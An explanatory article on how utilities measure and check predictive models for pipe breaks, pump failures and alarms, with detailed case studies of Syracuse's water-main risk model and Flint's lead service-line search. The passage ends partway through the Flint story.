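# AI decision support in water and sewerage: how predictive tools fail and how operators check them

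## What the tools do and how their errors are measured

Water and sewerage utilities are the public bodies and companies that supply drinking water and carry away sewage and stormwater. Some of them use statistical and machine-learning software, which finds patterns in past records, to help choose which pipes to replace, which pumps to visit, when to raise an alarm and how to run treatment plants. All such software makes mistakes. It is hard to measure how often, partly because a utility that acts on a correct warning usually prevents the problem that would have shown the warning was correct.

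Estimates of how widely utilities use AI differ. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a trade survey of 100 professionals, found AI adoption in asset management "almost nonexistent". In *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI* (2026), Xylem, which sells pumps and software to utilities, cites a count by the consultancy Bluefield Research of 107 utility-led AI initiatives in 2025. These findings can both be true, because the United States alone has tens of thousands of water systems, and 107 projects worldwide would hardly show up in a survey of 100 people.

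### From source to tap and from drain to river

*WIS 4-01-04* (2018), a specification from Water UK, the British water companies' trade body, lists the stages that a drinking-water risk assessment must cover. Rain collects in a catchment, and the company draws water from a river or borehole. It treats the water, stores it, and distributes it through mains to the plumbing inside each building. Drains carry wastewater from the building into sewers. Gravity moves most of the sewage, and pumping stations lift it where it cannot flow downhill. At the treatment works, solids settle out and bacteria supplied with air break down much of what remains before the water goes to a river or the sea.

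This equipment is spread over a wide area, so staff cannot watch each piece in person. *Cybersecurity for the Water and Wastewater Sector* (McCarthy, Stea and Faatz, 2023) describes a typical layout: a primary control station, regional control stations at the treatment centres, and remote stations that monitor pump stations and the distribution network. Sensors measure pressure, temperature and water chemistry, and small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run the machinery on site. Computers, sensors and controllers that run physical equipment are known as operational technology. The part that connects the sites is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). NIST's *SP 800-82r3*, the US standards institute's guide to securing such equipment, explains that a SCADA system collects readings from the field, sends them to a control centre and displays them,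 so that an operator can monitor or control the whole network in near real time.

Utilities use predictive software for several kinds of decisions, and the time available to check it ranges from years to seconds. A replacement plan, such as one based on pipe-break forecasts, covers years. Maintenance visits follow a schedule of days or weeks. An alarm may leave an operator minutes or hours to respond, and control software may act every few seconds. For sewage pumps, predictions often use data the utility already has, according to *Stop Guessing, Start Predicting Pump Failures*, a Xylem article in Water Online: how long each pump runs, how often it starts, and the level in the wet well, the chamber where sewage collects before the pumps lift it.

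### Advice and control

A control loop has a sensor, a controller and an actuator. In a pumping station, the sensor measures the level in the wet well, and the controller compares it with a target, called the set point. When the level rises too high, the controller switches on the pump motor, which is the actuator. NIST distinguishes three configurations. In an open loop, equipment follows established settings, like a pump on a timer. In a closed loop, the result feeds back into the next command. In manual mode, people control the system entirely.

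Closed-loop control is old and mostly routine; a float switch is one example. In a newer form, a learned model chooses the set points or moves the valves without a person approving each change. In decision support, the software ranks, forecasts or recommends, and a person decides. This resembles what NIST describes as a monitoring system, where no direct connection runs from sensor to actuator and a human analyses the readings in between.

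The distinction matters because a bad ranking of pipes has to get past an engineer, a budget meeting and probably a site visit before anyone digs, while a bad set point reaches the pump at once. A utility cannot always fix this by asking an operator to approve everything, since control cycles run from milliseconds to minutes and, as NIST notes, people may be unable to keep up reliably. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms for human oversight. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

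In practice, the distinction between decision support and closed-loop control is less clear than the terms suggest. An operator who accepts every recommended set point for six months is formally still making the decisions, but the plant behaves much as it would under closed-loop control. It does so without the engineered safeguards that closed-loop control should have, including a rehearsed procedure for returning to manual operation.

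### Counting errors

Suppose a utility has 10,000 pipes, of which 100 will break next year. A model flags 500 pipes, including 70 of the 100 that will break.

| | Will break | Will not break | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 430 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,470 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that match a real event, here 70 out of 500, or 14%. Recall is the share of real events that the tool flagged, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The 430 sound pipes on the list are false alarms, which are alerts with no real event.

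Accuracy is the share of all pipes that the model classifies correctly. It is the figure most likely to appear in a brochure, and the least useful. Here it is (70 + 9,470) / 10,000, or 95.4%. A model that flagged no pipes would find no breaks but would score higher, at 99%, because it would classify 9,900 pipes correctly.

Precision is low here because the base rate, which is how common the event is among everything considered, is only 1%. Precision has to be judged against that rate. Five hundred pipes picked at random would include about 5 that break, while the model's 500 flagged pipes include 70. That is 14 times better than chance, a respectable result even though about six in seven flagged pipes don't break. Whether it is good enough depends on what the utility does with a flag. If it replaces every flagged pipe, it pays for 500 replacements to prevent 70 breaks. Counting only that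 year's breaks, a break would have to cost about seven times as much as a replacement for the utility to recover its money. If it only sends someone to check each flagged pipe with a listening device, 14% precision may be well worth the cost.

Precision also depends on how common breaks are. If the same model is used in a newer town where only 20 pipes in 10,000 will break, and it still catches 70% of breaks and wrongly flags 4.3% of sound pipes, it will find 14 breaks among about 447 flags. Its precision drops to about 3%, although the model has not changed.

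Most models produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025) reports that, on one set of pump vibration readings, the field engineers' fixed limit of 5.0 millimetres per second produced no alerts, while a limit of 1.64, computed from the data, produced 37. The readings contained no critical fault, so they cannot show which limit would have caught one in time. The researchers had to add artificial critical alerts to train their classifier.

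### Testing on the past

To estimate these numbers before relying on a tool, developers train the model on some of the records and test it on the rest. Splitting the records at random can make the model look better than it is. If developers hold back a random fifth of ten years of pump readings, a reading from 10:05 can end up in the test data while a nearly identical one from 10:04 is in the training data. The model can then score well by reproducing what it learned from the 10:04 reading. Temporal validation avoids this by training on earlier years and testing on later ones, which also matches how the utility will use the model to predict from past records.

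*Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) cites evidence of how much the split can matter. The paper is an audit from a neighbouring field, as its pipelines carry two fluid phases at once, unlike a water main. In one wind-speed forecasting study it cites, accuracy differed by 20.5% between an appropriate and an inappropriate design. In another, on a ship's fuel consumption, random splitting could change which model performed best, which is more worrying for a buyer comparing products.

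A planned test can also turn out to be unusable. *Screening Communal Water Point Functionality and Nominal Capacity in Rural Nigeria* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a village pump or tap was working when someone recorded its status. The researchers trained it on records up to 2015 and tried it on the 874 later ones, all of which described broken water points. Without any working points, they could not compute the usual score (the chance that the model ranks a random working point above a random broken one), and they declined to call the exercise validation. They relied instead on holding out whole areas and whole states, which is a demanding test of how the model performs in new places rather than on later records.

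Good results on simulated data may also not carry over to real networks. In *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025), a method for telling leaks from sensor faults reached precision and recall of 0.99 or better in every category on simulated scenarios of the L-Town network. A simple baseline did too, except that it missed a tenth of the small leaks. Because the baseline did so well, the scenarios are probably too easy to show much about how the method would perform on a real network.

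A tool's measured accuracy also depends on lead time, meaning how far ahead of a failure it must give warning. A model that uses readings from the day before a machine fails will look better than one that must give warning early enough to book a crew. Simulations in *Discrete proportional-hazards modelling of lithium-ion battery end of life under interval inspection* (2026) confirm that such late information inflates apparent accuracy, so a recall figure means little unless it is reported with the amount of warning the tool gave.

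Precision and recall treat each prediction as a yes or no. Many tools give a probability instead, so it also matters how well they are calibrated, meaning how closely the predicted probabilities match the frequencies later observed. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of pipes a 10% chance of breaking, about one in ten of them will break. A model can rank pipes perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it doubles every probability. This doesn't matter if the utility only wants to find the 500 pipes most likely to break. But if it multiplies the probabilities by repair costs to set a budget, the budget will be about twice as large as it should be.

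Calibration worsens over time because of drift, a gradual change in a sensor, or in the system a model describes, that makes outputs less accurate. For example, a chlorine probe fouls and reads a little lower every week. When a utility replaces its worst iron mains, the remaining network breaks less often, so forecasts made in the previous decade are too high. The medical statistics paper *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* makes the general point that every model is reliable for only a limited time, and that this limit is usually not stated.

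Instruments also need calibration in the older sense, by comparison with a trusted reference, and the check is only as reliable as that reference. When the Drinking Water Inspectorate, which regulates drinking-water quality in England, audited the Ormesby treatment works in 2025, it found staff checking critical online monitors with handheld instruments that lacked sufficient evidence of calibration. Any error in those monitors would carry over into software that used their readings.

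### The pump that did not fail

Software flags a sewage pump because its vibration has risen and it draws more power than usual. The warning is reasonable to act on because vibration monitoring can reveal misalignment, imbalance or bearing wear before a major failure (*Non-Invasive Qualitative Vibration Analysis using Event Camera*, 2024). A crew replaces a bearing, and the pump runs for a year without trouble.

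When operators replace a bearing because of a warning, the maintenance log doesn't show whether the warning was right. The old bearing might have been a week from seizing or might have had five years left. This is a censored outcome, a result that nobody can observe because someone acted on the forecast first.

In the pipe example, if the utility replaces all 500 flagged pipes on 1 January, the 70 breaks among them never happen, and the year's records show only the 30 breaks that the model missed. Precision and recall calculated from those records are both 0%, even though the replacements prevented 70% of the breaks.

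Analysts have to assume whether a preventively replaced machine would have failed, and that assumption can determine the result. *A two-level machine learning framework for predictive maintenance* (2022) uses a strict rule that counts any alarm on such a machine as false. The opposite rule, counting every replacement as a failure avoided, would make a tool that flags pumps at random look very successful.

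Medical researchers have studied this problem longest. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes software that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the pressure holds, and the prediction counts as an error. Models that prompt the most successful treatments can therefore have the worst measured accuracy. The reverse happens when doctors withhold treatment because a model rates the patient's chances as poor. The patient dies, and the model appears correct. Similarly, if a utility stops servicing an old pump because software predicts it will fail, the pump could fail from lack of maintenance and make the prediction appear correct.

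Retraining on such records makes the problem worse. If crews fix every pump that vibrates, vibrating pumps will rarely fail in the new data, and the updated model will learn to treat vibration as harmless.

Statistics can recover part of the loss. When a utility replaces all its machines at a fixed interval, for instance, it never learns how long the long-lived ones would have lasted. An analyst who counts only the observed failures will underestimate lifetimes, and, as *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) explains, the utility may then replace machines too often. The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, uses every machine for as long as it was observed. It estimates the chance of surviving past age t as the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all failure ages tᵢ up to t, where dᵢ is the number of machines that fail at age tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still running just before.

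This works when the reason for removing a machine is unrelated to how close it was to failing, but the flagged pump is removed because it is judged close to failing. The battery simulations mentioned above measured the difference this makes using the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome (lower is better). When recorded variables explained which outcomes were missing, reweighting the remaining cases cut the bias in the score from −0.0081 to −0.0001. When the missing outcomes depended on the unseen failure time itself, a bias of −0.0206 remained after reweighting, so the model still appeared better than it was.

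Someone therefore has to collect the missing evidence, and the cheap way is to inspect the part that was removed. Pitted or cracked surfaces on a bearing show that the fault was real, and a clean bearing suggests a false alarm, but neither result establishes when the pump would have stopped.

The other way is to leave some alerts without action and see what happens. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) develops a version of this for medical risk scores, in which a random subset of people receives ordinary care without a score to guide it. The subset must be deliberately chosen at random. Cases that staff left alone are not a substitute, because staff had reasons for leaving them. The authors concede that the idea "appears ethically tenuous", but reply that the alternatives spread the inaccuracy over everyone. They also prove that,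 under their assumptions, the total cost grows only as N^(2/3) for a population of N, so a population eight times as large has four times the total cost.

The ethics are easier with pumps, provided the utility chooses its sites carefully. A station with a working standby pump and an independent high-level alarm can tolerate a pump failure. But evidence from such low-risk stations may not apply to a large station beside a river, where nobody would agree to wait and see whether a pump fails.

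### Trusting a tool too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: people overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. The second form can be measured fairly cleanly by recording a person's judgement before showing them the software's output, then counting how often they abandon a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, takes this measure from an earlier review.

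Automation bias is well known, but its strength among working professionals is less settled. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. Where experts did something close to their real jobs, the evidence was much weaker or absent. This is mildly reassuring about a control-room operator who has run the same plant for years, but less so about a contractor who has to clear 500 flags by Friday, because the contractor's incentives seem closer to those of the online workers.

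Operators can also make the opposite mistake and ignore alarms. Designers tend to set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing anything, and most alarms then turn out to be false. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, operators who get repeated false alarms trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf phenomenon. However, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which people complied at similar rates whatever the share of false alarms, and in its own experiment participants ignored both reliable and unreliable cues.

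Utilities do miss alarms. In February 2016, pumps failed at a Thames Water sewage works in Surbiton, and sewage burst out into a park and a river in New Malden. Staff failed to respond to more than 50 alarms over five hours, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2021), and a court later fined the company £4 million. IEMA's *Water company fined £4m for ‘catastrophic’ sewage leak* describes the alarms as high-priority ones that staff "either missed or ignored". Neither account gives the reason. Frequent false alarms may have led staff to disregard real ones, but understaffing or a bad screen layout would explain the failure equally well. Having no alarm was no better in Oxford in July 2016, when sewage poured into two streams for about 30 hours from a sewer that Thames Water knew was prone to blockage. The company had no system to detect a blockage, and canoeists reported the spill, according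 to the government's press release *Thames Water fined £4 million after 30 hour waterfall of sewage discharge* (2021).

### Assurance

For tools like these, assurance means evidence, gathered before and during use, that a tool is good enough for a named decision. The invented pipe model shows why the decision must be named. The model is probably good enough to decide where a leak-listening crew should start, but not to decide that the other 9,500 pipes need no attention, since 30 of them will break.

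Before a tool is used, the evidence includes a test on data from later years, at the base rate of the utility's own network and with realistic lead time. During use, the evidence is mostly records of what the tool flagged, what the crew found when they opened the pump, and when and why an operator overruled the software. The Ormesby audit shows that records of overrides can easily go missing, even with conventional equipment. The Drinking Water Inspectorate found no formal policy there on overriding critical alarms and shutdown systems, and required the company to make every override authorised, controlled and auditable.

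## Predicting water main breaks in Syracuse

Syracuse, a city of about 144,000 people in New York State, has some 500 miles of water mains and about 200 main breaks a year. After a break, a crew digs down to the pipe and welds a piece of iron over the crack. This restores the supply, but it leaves the rest of the old pipe in place and weakens the road above. In 2016 the city gave its records to Data Science for Social Good, a summer programme at the University of Chicago, to predict which mains would break next. Kumar, Rizvi and colleagues (2018) describe the resulting model in *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk of and Prevent Water Main Breaks*. Several of them worked for the city, so the figures come from both the tool's developers and its user.

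### Fifty-two blocks out of 5,263

The model estimates the chance that a city block will have at least one main break within three years. The block and the three-year period follow from how Syracuse spends its money on replacing mains. The city replaces the main under a whole block at a time, and it can afford about 52 blocks every three years. That is 1% of its 5,263 blocks, so replacing the mains under all of them would take about 300 years. The developers therefore judged each model by its precision among its 52 highest-scoring blocks.

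For each block, the model used the pipe's diameter, material, age and year of installation, the soil and rock type, the pressure zone, the condition of the road, and the number of earlier breaks on the block and within 100 feet. The data on breaks came from the Water Department's work orders for 2004 to 2015. Counting the breaks took some effort because dispatchers often opened a work order for a main break that turned out to be something else, according to *Chief Data Officer* (Edelstein, 2019), a blog post by the city official who then held that job and co-wrote the paper.

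The records of the pipes themselves were much worse. The city's map files held age, material and diameter for only 2% of the mains, so the team inferred the rest. It used property tax records to find when a house first stood on the block, and took that as the year the city laid the main. It assumed that mains laid before 1920 were cast iron and that those laid after 1960 were ductile iron, which is less brittle. For mains laid between those years, an intern looked up the pipes in the original engineers' hand-drawn notebooks. The team then applied its findings for one block to the whole street.

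These guesses limit what anyone can learn from the model about why pipes break. Kumar and colleagues were surprised that material was unimportant, since the Water Department had long considered cast iron inferior. But for pipes dated outside 1920 to 1960, the team had mostly inferred the material from the year, so material could add almost no information beyond the year itself.

### How the model scores a block

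The best model used gradient boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts blocks by a series of yes-or-no questions. It might ask whether a block has had more than two breaks in five years, then whether the main is narrower than eight inches, then whether the city laid it before 1930, and give each resulting group its own score. One such tree is crude. Boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. The final score is a weighted sum:

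f(X) = β₁h₁(X) + β₂h₂(X) + … + β₁₀₀h₁₀₀(X)

Here X stands for the block's inputs, hⱼ(X) is the output of tree j, and βⱼ is that tree's weight. The Syracuse model had 100 trees, each at most three questions deep and fitted to a random half of the training data. Limiting the depth and the data makes it harder for the model to memorise individual blocks.

The team used temporal validation on several three-year periods, such as 2013 to 2015, and combined the results. The last column of the table below shows each precision multiplied by 52. Logistic regression combines weighted inputs into one probability, and a random forest averages the predictions of many separately trained decision trees.

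| How the 52 blocks were chosen | Precision | Blocks that broke, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.08 | 4 |
| Oldest pipes | 0.10 | 5 |
| Single decision tree | 0.41 | 21 |
| Most past breaks | 0.48 | 25 |
| Logistic regression | 0.58 | 30 |
| Random forest | 0.60 | 31 |
| Boosted trees | 0.62 | 32 |

The model correctly picks about 32 blocks, compared with 25 for a list of past breaks. That is a gain of seven blocks in three years over a rule that needs only a spreadsheet, and plain logistic regression provides five of the seven. The City of Syracuse's *Infrastructure Final Report*, which its innovation team wrote about the 2016 projects, instead compares the model with random choice and gives an expected six-fold improvement. But the past-breaks rule is already six times better than chance, and the Water Department presumably wasn't choosing streets at random.

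The simple rule is arguably worse than its score. Mitchum points out in *Preventive Care for the City's Circulatory System*, the Chicago programme's own account, that most breaks happen where there has been none before, so a city that goes by past breaks will keep returning to a few neighbourhoods. The model partly shares this weakness, because its most important input is the number of breaks on the block in the last five years. Kumar and colleagues do not report how many of the 32 were first-time breaks.

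The random row also gives the base rate of breaks, about 8% of all blocks (some 420) in a three-year period. The 32 correct choices are under 8% of those blocks (recall is 0.07 in the paper), so even if the city had replaced all 52 mains on the first day, more than nine in ten of the blocks due to break would still have broken. This is mostly because of the budget, since a perfect list of 52 would have reached only about 12% of them.

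The 0.62 might slightly overstate the model's performance, because the team chose its best model on the same test periods that it reported. When many models are compared, the best score is often partly due to luck.

### What happened on the riskiest blocks

Kumar and colleagues also tested the model on future breaks. They retrained it on data up to the end of 2015 and scored every block's risk for 2016 to 2018. They reported that by the end of 2017, 33 breaks had occurred on the 52 blocks it had ranked riskiest.

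The figure of 33 is a count of breaks, while the model predicts which blocks will have one. A main that broke three times would add three to the total, and repeats are common in Syracuse, where about 600 breaks in three years fell on only some 420 blocks. The 33 breaks could therefore have been on 33 blocks or perhaps 20, and the paper doesn't specify which. Edelstein later reported that 32 of the top 50 mains had broken after the full three years, "many of them more than once", so it is much more likely that the 33 included repeats than that each was on a different block.

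Thirty-two out of 50 is 64%, exactly what the Chicago team had forecast, which is good evidence that the precision measured on old records was real. However, the result comes from a short post by one of the paper's authors, and neither the post nor the paper reports how many of the 50 blocks with the most past breaks had a break over the same three years. The earlier tests suggest that about 24 would have. The trial therefore supports the model's precision, but the evidence that the model beats the simple rule still comes from the historical tests.

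Edelstein writes that the city didn't have the money to replace all the riskiest mains, so most of them stayed in the ground long enough for someone to see whether they broke. This made the trial unusually clean, because no one can tell whether a replaced main would have broken.

Syracuse used the scores mainly to decide what to do when a road was going to be open anyway. An example of the model's output lists a block of East Hampton Avenue with a risk score of 81 and a road rated 8 out of 10, and a block of South Hardy Drive with a score of 74 and a road rated 4. An engineer might reasonably start with South Hardy Drive, since its road needs work sooner and the city could replace the main at the same time. Otherwise, the city might have to cut into the new surface later. According to the innovation team's report, 30% of the roads resurfaced between 2009 and 2014 had at least one cut in them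 within five years. The city also used the scores to place leak sensors and to persuade developers to replace a main while they were building. Kumar and colleagues put the savings from such joint projects at more than $1.2 million but do not show the calculation.

There is little later evidence about the project. The innovation team depended on a three-year grant that was due to end in 2017, according to Government Technology's *Syracuse, N.Y., Tests Technology that Predicts Water Main Breaks*. In March 2025 the water commissioner told city councillors that there had been 119 main breaks so far that year, against 66 by the same point in 2024. He planned to start leak detection early, hire a drone company and consult outside engineers, according to Pukatch (2025) in *City of Syracuse working to fix a water supply shortage*. The City of Syracuse's *2027 2032 capital improvement program* sets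 aside $10 million a year for main replacement, to be coordinated with street reconstruction "when appropriate". Its descriptions of the water projects do not mention a break-risk model, though staff may still consult the scores.

The bad winter of 2025 is not evidence against the model, because the model only ranks pipes by risk and cannot prevent breaks. The commissioner also described conditions he had never seen, including a frozen 16-inch main. But if nobody has retrained the model, its predictions still rely on break records that end in 2015.

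### Do such models work elsewhere?

A city with records as poor as Syracuse's might prefer a model trained on other utilities' records. Laven (2024) tested this approach in *Practical Application of Machine Learning to Water Pipe Failure Prediction*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, using about 582,000 pipe segments and 154,000 breaks from six utilities in Canada, the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore. Laven trained the model on five utilities, tested it on later years at the sixth, and repeated this until each utility had been left out once. The highest-scoring 10% of pipes included more than half of those that broke within five years. Models trained on each utility's own records performed equally well.

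Laven describes an earlier, less encouraging study of pooling, in which Chen and colleagues trained models on breaks at six American utilities from 2005 to 2015 and tested them on breaks from 2016 to 2018. Adding the other utilities' records to a utility's own brought no overall improvement, and the researchers concluded that data quality mattered more than quantity. The two results are compatible, because other utilities' records seem able to substitute for a utility's own without adding much to good ones. A utility would still need to know its pipes' diameters and materials, and Laven's method also uses two years of local breaks to convert the scores into expected numbers of breaks.

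Laven's data also help explain why ranking by age did so badly in Syracuse. Across the six utilities, the break rate peaked when pipes were around 40 years old and then fell for several decades. One plausible reason is that the weakest pipes break early and get replaced, so mains that last a century are often sturdy. If Syracuse's mains behaved similarly, a list of the oldest pipes would have missed those at the ages when breaks are most common. The ages used in the ranking were also guesses, which would have made it less accurate still.

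In Australia, Western Water, a utility serving about 160,000 people west of Melbourne, worked with government data scientists on a random forest model. Weeraddana, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Utilizing Machine Learning to Prevent Water Main Breaks by Understanding Pipeline Failure Drivers*, report that inspecting the highest-ranked 10% of the network would find more than 30% of bursts. This figure isn't directly comparable with Laven's result of over half, because it is for 10% of the total pipe length, while Laven's is for 10% of the pipes. The difference matters because utilities pay for new mains by the foot. Laven found that a pipe's chance of breaking rises in proportion to its length, so a list of the likeliest pipes will contain many long ones, and 10% of the pipes could be a good deal more than 10% of the length.

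It is also unclear whether Western Water's model was tested on data used to train it. According to the paper's text, the model was trained on breaks from 2005 to 2015 and tested on breaks from 2013 to 2016, which would put three of the four test years in the training data. But a chart caption contradicts this, describing a rolling test in which each year was predicted only from earlier years. If the text is correct, only the 2016 result counts as a forecast.

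### Scores that look better than they are

The Western Water paper also reports that the model identified nine of the ten suburbs with the worst fitting failures (roughly, leaks at joints and connections) in each year from 2013 to 2016. But its lists for 2013 and 2016 contain the same ten suburbs in a different order, so a planner who reused the 2013 list in 2016 would have done equally well. In another test, 27 of the model's 30 riskiest suburbs for bursts were among the actual worst 30. With about 40 suburbs to choose from, a random selection of 30 would match 22 or 23 on average.

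Academic papers more often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen pipe that will break above a randomly chosen one that won't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Most of the studies that Laven reviews report scores between 0.8 and 0.9, and Laven's own model scores over 0.85. The AUC doesn't account for how rare breaks are, so these high scores can be misleading.

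In Laven's data there are about 1.5 breaks a year for every 100 pipes, so about 150 of every 10,000 pipes would break in a year. A model with an AUC of about 0.88 could catch 80% of the breaks while wrongly flagging 20% of the sound pipes. It would then flag 120 pipes that break and 1,970 that don't, a precision of just under 6%. Its F1 score, an average of precision and recall that falls closer to the lower of the two, would be 0.11. A vendor can choose which of these figures to publish for the same model. A shorter list would have better precision, so Syracuse was sensible to measure only the 52 blocks it could afford.

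A very high AUC can also be a sign that the model was given information about the failures it was meant to predict. One study of a Colombian network reached an AUC above 0.99, and Laven suspects that its count of "previous failures" included failures from the prediction period. Laven once made the same mistake and also got an AUC above 0.99. Other studies in the review leaked information less obviously, for example by using all the years of data to map the districts where pipes often break and then testing on some of those years.

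### Which break matters most

Even with a sound model and an accurate precision figure, a utility couldn't simply replace the pipes at the top of the list, because a repair usually costs much less than a new main. Laven cites a utility in New Jersey that put the average break at $4,000 and new pipe at $225 a foot. An average Syracuse block has about 500 feet of main. At the New Jersey prices, replacing it would cost about $113,000, the price of 28 repairs. Even if the block had a break every year, the new main would take 28 years to pay for itself.

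The case for replacement therefore depends heavily on a break's other effects, such as flooded basements, a ruined road or a closed business, which vary widely from street to street. Willis (2026) reports in *Syracuse crews tackle water main breaks that caused cave-ins* that a July 2026 break on North Geddes Street swallowed a car and closed a motorway exit for several days. The Syracuse model would treat such a break the same as a hairline crack, because the city recorded both as "Main Break/Leak".

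Ranking pipes by their probability of breaking may even favor those whose breaks do less harm. Kumar and colleagues and Laven both found that wide pipes break less often than narrow ones, so a list of the most likely breaks will tend to fill up with small pipes in residential streets. But wide mains carry more water to more people and can do more damage when they fail.

The usual remedy is to multiply the probability of a break by its consequence. If a main in a quiet street has a 60% chance of breaking within three years and the break would cost $10,000, the expected cost is $6,000. If a main under a hospital has a 3% chance and the break would cost $1 million, the expected cost is $30,000. The hospital main should come first, even though it probably won't break. Western Water combines its model's output with consequence ratings in this way when it plans investment.

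Utilities often lack the cost records and well-calibrated probabilities needed to multiply a break's probability by its cost. Laven notes that they rarely record what past failures cost. Syracuse's probabilities were well calibrated for low-risk blocks, but the highest band of predicted probabilities contained only six cases, too few to check calibration for the blocks where the city would be spending its money.

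*Risk-based Renewal Prioritization Models (RPM) for Potable Water Pipeline Infrastructure Systems* (Vishwakarma, 2025), a Virginia Tech doctoral dissertation, presents separate models for the likelihood and the consequence of pipe failure. Each scores a pipe from 0 to 5, and the consequence score covers economic, environmental and social effects. A third model draws up a replacement programme that fits the budget and takes account of fairness and of what crews can practically build. Vishwakarma's review found that real-world validation of existing tools was limited and often internal to the organisation. The dissertation therefore sets out procedures for checking the results against field inspections, past failures and expert judgement at several American utilities. In tests on past data, the combined models beat rankings by age and other rules of thumb on accuracy, calibration and risk removed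 per dollar.

Utilities most want the last of these measures, and it is the hardest to verify. Inspectors can dig up a pipe and measure its wall, and a utility can test a forecast of breaks against past ones. But a utility may have no record of a main breaking under a hospital, so the consequence score for such a main depends largely on the judgement of people who know the site.

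## Finding lead pipes in Flint

In April 2014 a state-appointed emergency manager switched Flint, Michigan, to water from the Flint River, and the city failed to treat the water to prevent pipe corrosion. Lead leached into the tap water, mainly from service lines, the small pipes that connect buildings to the water mains. Two years later the city started a programme called FAST Start to replace as many hazardous lines as its funding allowed. A line counted as hazardous if any part of it was lead or galvanised steel. Syracuse had needed to forecast which mains would break, but Flint only needed to know what its service lines were made of. A crew could check any house by digging, but a full excavation cost at least $2,500 and the city had more than 55,000 parcels of land.

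Officials eventually found over 100,000 handwritten index cards and a set of annotated maps. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compares these records with what crews and inspectors later saw. Of 1,489 homes that the records listed as copper, 365 had lead or galvanised steel in at least one section. Of 84 listed as lead, 24 were copper throughout. In the first large batch of excavations, in autumn 2016, crews found lead in 165 of 171 lines, although the records had indicated it at only 40% of those homes.

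### How the model chose homes

Jacob Abernethy and Eric Schwartz, then both at the University of Michigan, began helping FAST Start in the summer of 2016. Crews had dug only where they expected lead, mostly in three neighbourhoods, and a model trained on those homes would have predicted too much lead everywhere else. The researchers therefore pressed for exploratory digs with a hydrovac truck, which loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it up. The truck digs a small hole at the property line, where the city's section of the service line meets the owner's, and exposes the metal on both sides. A hole could cost as little as $250, but a fifth to a quarter of attempts failed because the equipment cannot get through pavement.

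The resulting system, ActiveRemediation, works in a repeating cycle that starts by estimating the probability that each home has a hazardous line. Boosted decision trees, the method that also did best in Syracuse, calculate these probabilities from the home's age, value and location, the old city records, water tests and the lines that crews have already exposed. Another statistical layer then adjusts the results by voting precinct, pulling the estimate for a precinct with few digs towards the city average.

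The system then picks homes at random for hydrovac inspection, favoring those where it is less certain whether the pipe is lead. Inspecting a home with a 99% chance of lead would add almost no information. After the inspections, the model recalculates every probability, and replacement crews go to the homes with the highest ones. Inspections can also save money, because a replacement crew that digs up a copper line wastes $2,500. A $250 inspection beforehand is therefore worth the cost whenever the chance of copper is above 10%, ignoring inspections that fail.

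Splitting the homes at random into training and test sets would overstate this model's accuracy, as it does with pump readings taken a minute apart, because neighbouring houses often have the same kind of pipe. Contractors in Flint took on homes in groups, so the model had to work on streets where nobody had dug. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020) report in *Getting the Lead Out* that they therefore kept whole neighbourhoods out of the training data and tested the model on those.

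The scores in the 2018 paper come from an easier test, on a random quarter of the homes that crews had already visited. The AUC averaged 0.94 and the accuracy was 91.6%. The paper seems to have swapped its two error rates, which contradict its introduction. With the rates swapped back, the model missed 3% of hazardous lines and wrongly flagged 27% of safe ones. Combined with the accuracy, these rates imply that about 77% of the test homes had hazardous lines, so calling every line hazardous would have been about 77% accurate.

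### A new contractor

By the end of 2017, crews had checked 8,833 homes and replaced the lines at 6,228 of them, or 70%, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), a reprint of a report in The Atlantic. The city then hired AECOM, an engineering firm, for $5 million to speed up the work. The old team's contract had ended in October and AECOM's began on 28 December, so the two never worked side by side. Schwartz said in a court declaration that he sent AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, five emails between January and May 2018 and got no reply. Wong said AECOM had received only a "heat map" of the city, while Schwartz said his team had offered a score for every address.

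AECOM set up ten zones across the city and initially assigned contractors 600 addresses in each. By mid-December 2018, contractors had checked 10,531 properties and found 1,567 hazardous lines, a rate of 15%. Much of the digging was in areas with little lead. Between January and August, crews checked 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found lead at 46. In the Fifth Ward, where the model expected the most remaining lead, they found it in 156 of 163 digs.

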